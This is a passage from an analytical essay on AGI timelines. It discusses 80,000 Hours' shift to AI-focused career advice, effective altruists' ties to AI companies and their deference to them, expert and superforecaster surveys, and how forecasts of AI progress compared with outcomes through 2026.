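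A lobbyist loses little by acting on a forecast like that, since a year's campaign for slower development is still useful if AGI comes in 2032, but a student choosing a degree can't change plans every nine months. 80,000 Hours advises both, and unlike an individual, it can have thousands of people prepare for different dates, some early and some late. Ord's approach therefore suits its advice as a whole better, while Jurkovic's suits people who already have the right skills and contacts. Todd's 2026 advice to younger people is closer to Ord's approach than the urgent 2025 announcement would suggest.

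### The objections to narrowing 80,000 Hours

Many critics agreed that AI deserved more work but still wanted 80,000 Hours to stay broad. In a reply to 80,000 Hours, a commenter called Rocky proposed keeping at least a lean version of the old organisation and launching the AI work under a new name. The old organisation had built up trust, search rankings and experience over thirteen years, which smaller groups couldn't quickly replace. Staff answered that they had considered a separate website, but that the main question was what to do with the people and audience they already had. A new organisation would take time to set up, and the existing site would still not show how urgent they thought AI was.

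This is a good answer if AGI is close, since an audience built by 2029 would be of little use. But it doesn't show that the broad service is worth less than the AI one. Another commenter pointed out that both may be needed, in which case it matters which gap a different organisation could fill more easily. Career advice isn't a natural monopoly, and Probably Good already offers it across causes. An AI-only organisation would have started with no audience.

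Losing newcomers is a more serious drawback. An organiser at the University of Chicago said their group would probably stop sending members of its introductory course to 80,000 Hours for advice. Romain, who co-founded a French charity that raises money for effective causes, found effective altruism through the site while looking for general career advice. He would have skipped a site about AI, yet he now gives the largest share of his donations to AI work. If there are many like him, a narrower front page could leave AI safety with fewer future supporters.

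Chana Messinger, a new staff member, conceded that this was "definitely a hit" but thought it was worth taking. Her colleagues hoped to reach new audiences, such as older people who respond to urgency. They also kept the general career guide. One commenter thought it more honest to tell newcomers where the advice leads than to appear open.

Others worried about credibility if AI stalled. Staff accepted that their reputation might suffer, but noted that slow progress would probably be better for the world. AI has not stalled so far, and in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that his March 2025 forecasts had been too slow. The risk remains because people will still remember the 2030 date, and Ord says most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

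80,000 Hours is harder to defend on consultation. It presented the change as already decided, and one sympathetic commenter would have liked more notice. Nick Laing, another commenter, thought the announcement skipped the most obvious downsides for the community. Niel Bowerman apologised for the hurt it had caused, and Messinger said that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. A few months' warning would have done little harm, even on a short timeline, and would have let student groups and other advisers prepare.

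The announcement also did not say what would reverse the decision. 80,000 Hours said it was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, such as new information about where AI is heading or about its own ability to help. It set no threshold or date for either. It does let critics make their case, as Wiblin's interview with Ord shows. But without a threshold, supporters can explain away each disappointing year.

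In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) at least sets a date, proposing that people worried about AI doom seriously reconsider that focus if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as in 2025. Valentine admits to not knowing how to define "basically the same" precisely, which shows how hard such a test is to write, but a charity with a measurable forecast could write a more precise one.

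### How far the rest of the movement followed

The chief of staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied to 80,000 Hours that the centre would keep its "principles-first" approach, which means promoting the movement's ideas rather than one cause. It agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important and expected to help fill some of the gaps. A member of 80,000 Hours' staff described a rough division of labour among job boards, with Probably Good leaning towards global health and Animal Advocacy Careers covering animals.

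80,000 Hours had also favoured existential risks more strongly than the wider community for years. zdgroff cited the EA Survey, a poll of people in the movement, to show that existential risk is not the top cause for most of them. About 30% said they wouldn't have become involved if effective altruism hadn't focused on their top cause. These figures are second-hand, and because they predate the change, they don't measure how opinion moved afterwards. They suggest, however, that an all-AI movement would have lost many people.

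James Fodor has described AGI by 2030 as the mainstream view among effective altruists. This is his impression, and the survey figures can't confirm it because they cover which causes people prioritize, not when they expect AGI. Someone can put AI first without expecting AGI soon, as 80,000 Hours did in 2016.

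## Whether effective altruists trust AI company insiders too much

Readers who can't check Todd's argument may accept his date for AGI because people they trust accept it, which is called deference. Critics say effective altruists defer to the wrong people, namely the leaders and employees of AI companies, and ignore larger groups that expect AGI later.

### Money, selection and friendship

AI companies need investors, and predicting that AGI is near attracts them. Todd began his 2025 article with the forecasts of three company heads, and commenters on the EA Forum copy thought this was a weak opening. One said that overhyping was part of an executive's job, and that nobody takes tobacco companies very seriously on the safety of tobacco. Another brought up Elon Musk, who said nearly every year from 2015 to 2025 that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away. This commenter suspected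 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had the same habit, because he gave a timeline of two to three years in 2023 and again 20 months later.

The comparison is a bit unfair to Amodei. In 2023 he was describing a model that would seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and chatbots arguably reached that level on time. In 2025 he meant a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His claim that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months is a clearer miss. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts for that year, includes it. As Bouchard pointed out, Amodei later said this had come true inside Anthropic and some other companies, then narrowed the claim to many teams at Anthropic.

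AI companies don't exaggerate everything. Another commenter noticed that Anthropic expected revenue of only $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI $100–120 billion in 2029, which seemed far too little for firms about to build AGI. Todd guessed that OpenAI thought investors wouldn't believe a higher figure. The commenter asked whether that meant OpenAI was honest when it said AGI was coming soon and lying when its projections implied otherwise. The question was fair, but by September 2026 Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion, nearly twice its projection for 2027.

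Insiders would lean towards early dates even if they had nothing to gain and answered honestly, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to join a company building it, and people who come to doubt it have more reason to leave. One commenter suggested asking technicians off the record instead of chief executives, which would reduce the hype but not this selection effect.

Effective altruists also know many of these insiders personally. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* lists some of the links. Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. He advised Open Philanthropy while sharing a house with Holden Karnofsky. When the post appeared, the chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a member of the trust that can in theory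 exercise significant control over Anthropic. Staff also move from effective altruist organisations to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the movement's largest funder to help design Claude's character.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* expects effective altruism to have an outsized influence on where Anthropic's newly wealthy staff donate. The higher investors value the company, the more those staff can give, so many EA charities stand to gain from optimism that they ought to be questioning.

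Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement is too close to the companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wants humanists to lead instead. Williams is criticizing the movement's loyalties more than its forecasts. Someone could accept the whole argument and still expect AGI by 2030, in which case the movement's ties to the companies would matter even more.

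These links could lead effective altruists to count the same opinion many times. If thirty people got their timelines from one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than thirty independent judgements. The links don't make an early date for AGI wrong, and friends inside the companies may pass on useful information.

### The groups that expect AGI later

Complaints on the EA Forum that experts are being ignored come largely from one person, Bouchard, whose argument about inefficient learning came up earlier. She wrote the October 2025 post on researchers' forecasts, a November 2025 critique of a major expert survey, the December 2025 post on the "AI bubble", and another sceptical post in October 2026. This doesn't weaken her arguments, but the four posts represent only one critic's view.

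In her October post, she asked why effective altruists trust a minority of experts over the majority. She suspected a filter bubble, since people are more likely to repeat a startlingly early guess than a dull late one. In December she hoped that a crash in AI shares would prompt soul-searching like that after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major EA donor. She feared that believers would instead keep predicting later dates for AGI.

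A crash would show that investors had paid too much, but investors can overpay for a technology that works, so it would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. Her claim that AI had little practical use for businesses also looks much weaker now, given the growth in revenue since.

Todd reviewed the rival forecasts in 2025 in *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours page on which some figures have since been updated. The table adds the newest results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. LEAP also polls superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly short-term ones about geopolitics.

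| Who, and when they answered | 25% chance of AGI by | 50% chance of AGI by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | 2081 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site, January 2025 | 2027 | 2031 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026, if AGI comes before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026, on the same condition | not given | 2047 |

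The rows use different definitions. The researchers' figures are for AI that can do every task better or more cheaply than people. The median date for that was 2047, but it was 2116 when the same survey asked about automating every occupation, even though an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Todd suggests that respondents may have had jobs such as the priesthood in mind, or may not have thought very carefully. The Metaculus definition requires robotic skills but doesn't test whether AI can work on something for weeks. A commenter on the 2026 Forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* mentions a survey question whose answer changed by a factor of 750,000 depending on the wording.

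Todd had a good reason to discount the 2022 superforecasters, who answered before ChatGPT existed and had already been wrong about the growth of computing power. That reason doesn't apply to the LEAP panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel answered in April and May 2026, well after useful agents had appeared. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed at some point before 2100. Combined with the conditional dates, this implies very roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

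LEAP's standard is high. The AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Waiting for a majority of experts to agree may also add some delay. Even so, informed outsiders who have seen recent models expect AGI much later than the company heads do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) found the same gap in the panel's earlier answers.

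The surveys don't give Bouchard much support either. She puts the chance of AGI before 2033 at significantly less than 0.1%, whereas the researchers she cites gave a 10% chance that AI could do every task by 2027. She calls all such numbers, including her own, guesses. But if effective altruists should give more weight to the majority of experts, they should expect AGI later than Todd does and much earlier than Bouchard does.

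### Todd's reply, and the plane that might explode

Todd argues that company leaders' forecasts deserve some weight because leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else. But he doesn't consider any of the three groups he discusses reliable. Leaders have an interest in hype, most AI researchers have never practised forecasting, and superforecasters often know little about AI. So he prefers to reason from what drives AI progress. When commenters pressed him about the leaders, he said he was critical of using their forecasts and that his argument "doesn't rest on this".

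That is true of the argument's logic, but one commenter reasonably asked why, in that case, he had quoted the executives at the top. His readers also still have to rely on insiders, because some of his evidence about the drivers comes from the companies, including the surveys in which Anthropic's staff reported how much faster they were coding. Outsiders can more easily check METR's tests and the companies' revenue.

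80,000 Hours argues by analogy that disagreement among experts is no reason to relax. If 30% of experts say your plane will explode and 70% say it won't, it argues, you shouldn't dismiss the risk and board because there's no consensus.

This works as an argument for precaution, even with considerable distrust of the insiders. Suppose one group of experts gives AGI before 2030 a 50% chance and another gives it 5%. Someone who puts 30% of the weight on the first group gets 18.5%. Halving that weight because of the group's financial interests still gives about 12%. The result drops below 10%, Todd's lower limit for a reasonable view, only if the first group gets less than about 11% of the weight.

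The analogy doesn't help with timing, however. A passenger only needs to know whether this flight is safe, and can usually take another one. Someone choosing between a quick campaign and a five-year degree needs to know whether AGI is more likely in 2029 or 2039, and they can't learn that from a split among experts. It also matters how the 30% reached their view, because if they all heard it from the same engineer, the passenger really has only one warning.

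*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) is a November 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who has long argued for later AGI dates. They differ mainly on whether AI could improve itself without more chips. It would do this by finding ever more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Both think even Erdil's figure calls for serious planning.

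Erdil works at Google DeepMind, while Kokotajlo works at the independent AI Futures Project, so the insider is the one who expects AGI later. Two people prove little about insiders in general, but they show that working at an AI company doesn't determine what someone believes.

### How the forecasts have done

By October 2026, forecasts could be judged by their results as well as by the forecasters' motives. Todd scored about 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The table includes the main results. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

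| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | Todd's 2025 article: 6 hours by end of 2026 | Over 16 hours by September 2026 |
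| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | Around $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. If a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, a later step of the same size doubles it again, from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect closer to 12%.

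AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts came closer in 2025, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities,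 2026) certified it as correct, about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to defer to researchers or superforecasters instead of insiders, but it supports the insiders less than it first appears to.

Todd was assessing his own predictions. He made his LEAP forecasts formally and in advance, which helps, but the figures in his 2025 article were looser extrapolations. He also cites *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project published both, so it was also assessing its own work.

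Some of Todd's verdicts are generous. He thinks his forecast of a six-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 is on track, but the best models in September still managed only about three hours, so the horizon would have to double in less than four months. The LEAP experts' forecast of 3.4 hours looked much too low when METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed, but it could still turn out closer than Todd's. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too high, as he admits.

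Other reviews are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a separate set of forecasts and found the median almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% forecast, 40.7% achieved). The median forecast was about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer use and 20 too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. So some forecasters did anticipate the progress of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* records optimists' failed predictions, such as Aidan McLau's 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem that year. It also marks Gary Marcus correct for predicting that no single system would complete more than four of a list of hard tasks by the end of 2025. By contrast, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), another forecaster's review of their own predictions, reports that AI had finished two Pokémon games by June. The forecaster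 had thought AI probably wouldn't play such a game as well as a typical ten-year-old that year.

The larger problem is that most of the questions concern either revenue or benchmarks with checkable answers, where reinforcement learning works best. Almost none test the messy work on which the case for AGI by 2030 is weakest. The questions are also not independent, because the faster trend continued, which pushed nearly all the answers in the same direction. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

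An older Open Philanthropy study of forecasts from a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes also gives reason for caution. It found that people underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

### Stretching the insiders' dates

Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, readers should expect it in six to 18, or one to three times as long as the leaders say. In January 2025, Amodei was relatively confident about the next two to three years. By this rule, that means January 2027 to January 2034. Demis Hassabis's "3–5 years" from the same month becomes 2028 to 2040.

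It isn't clear that the rule applies to Amodei's forecast of two to three years. Todd derived it from forecasts over a few months, which are too short to show whether the delay grows with the length of the forecast or is fixed at some length up to a year. With a fixed delay, Amodei's forecast would become 2027 to early 2029. The slowdown in chip supply that Todd expects around 2030 could make the delay longer than either pattern implies, and a feedback loop in AI research could make it shorter. Company leaders can also argue for years about whether a system counts as AGI, whereas benchmark scores are public.

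One longer forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that in March 2025 Anthropic officially told the US government to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The article was sceptical of this forecast. AI's results in mathematics now meet that description, but the forecast was about most disciplines. Under Todd's rule, Anthropic would have until about the end of 2030.
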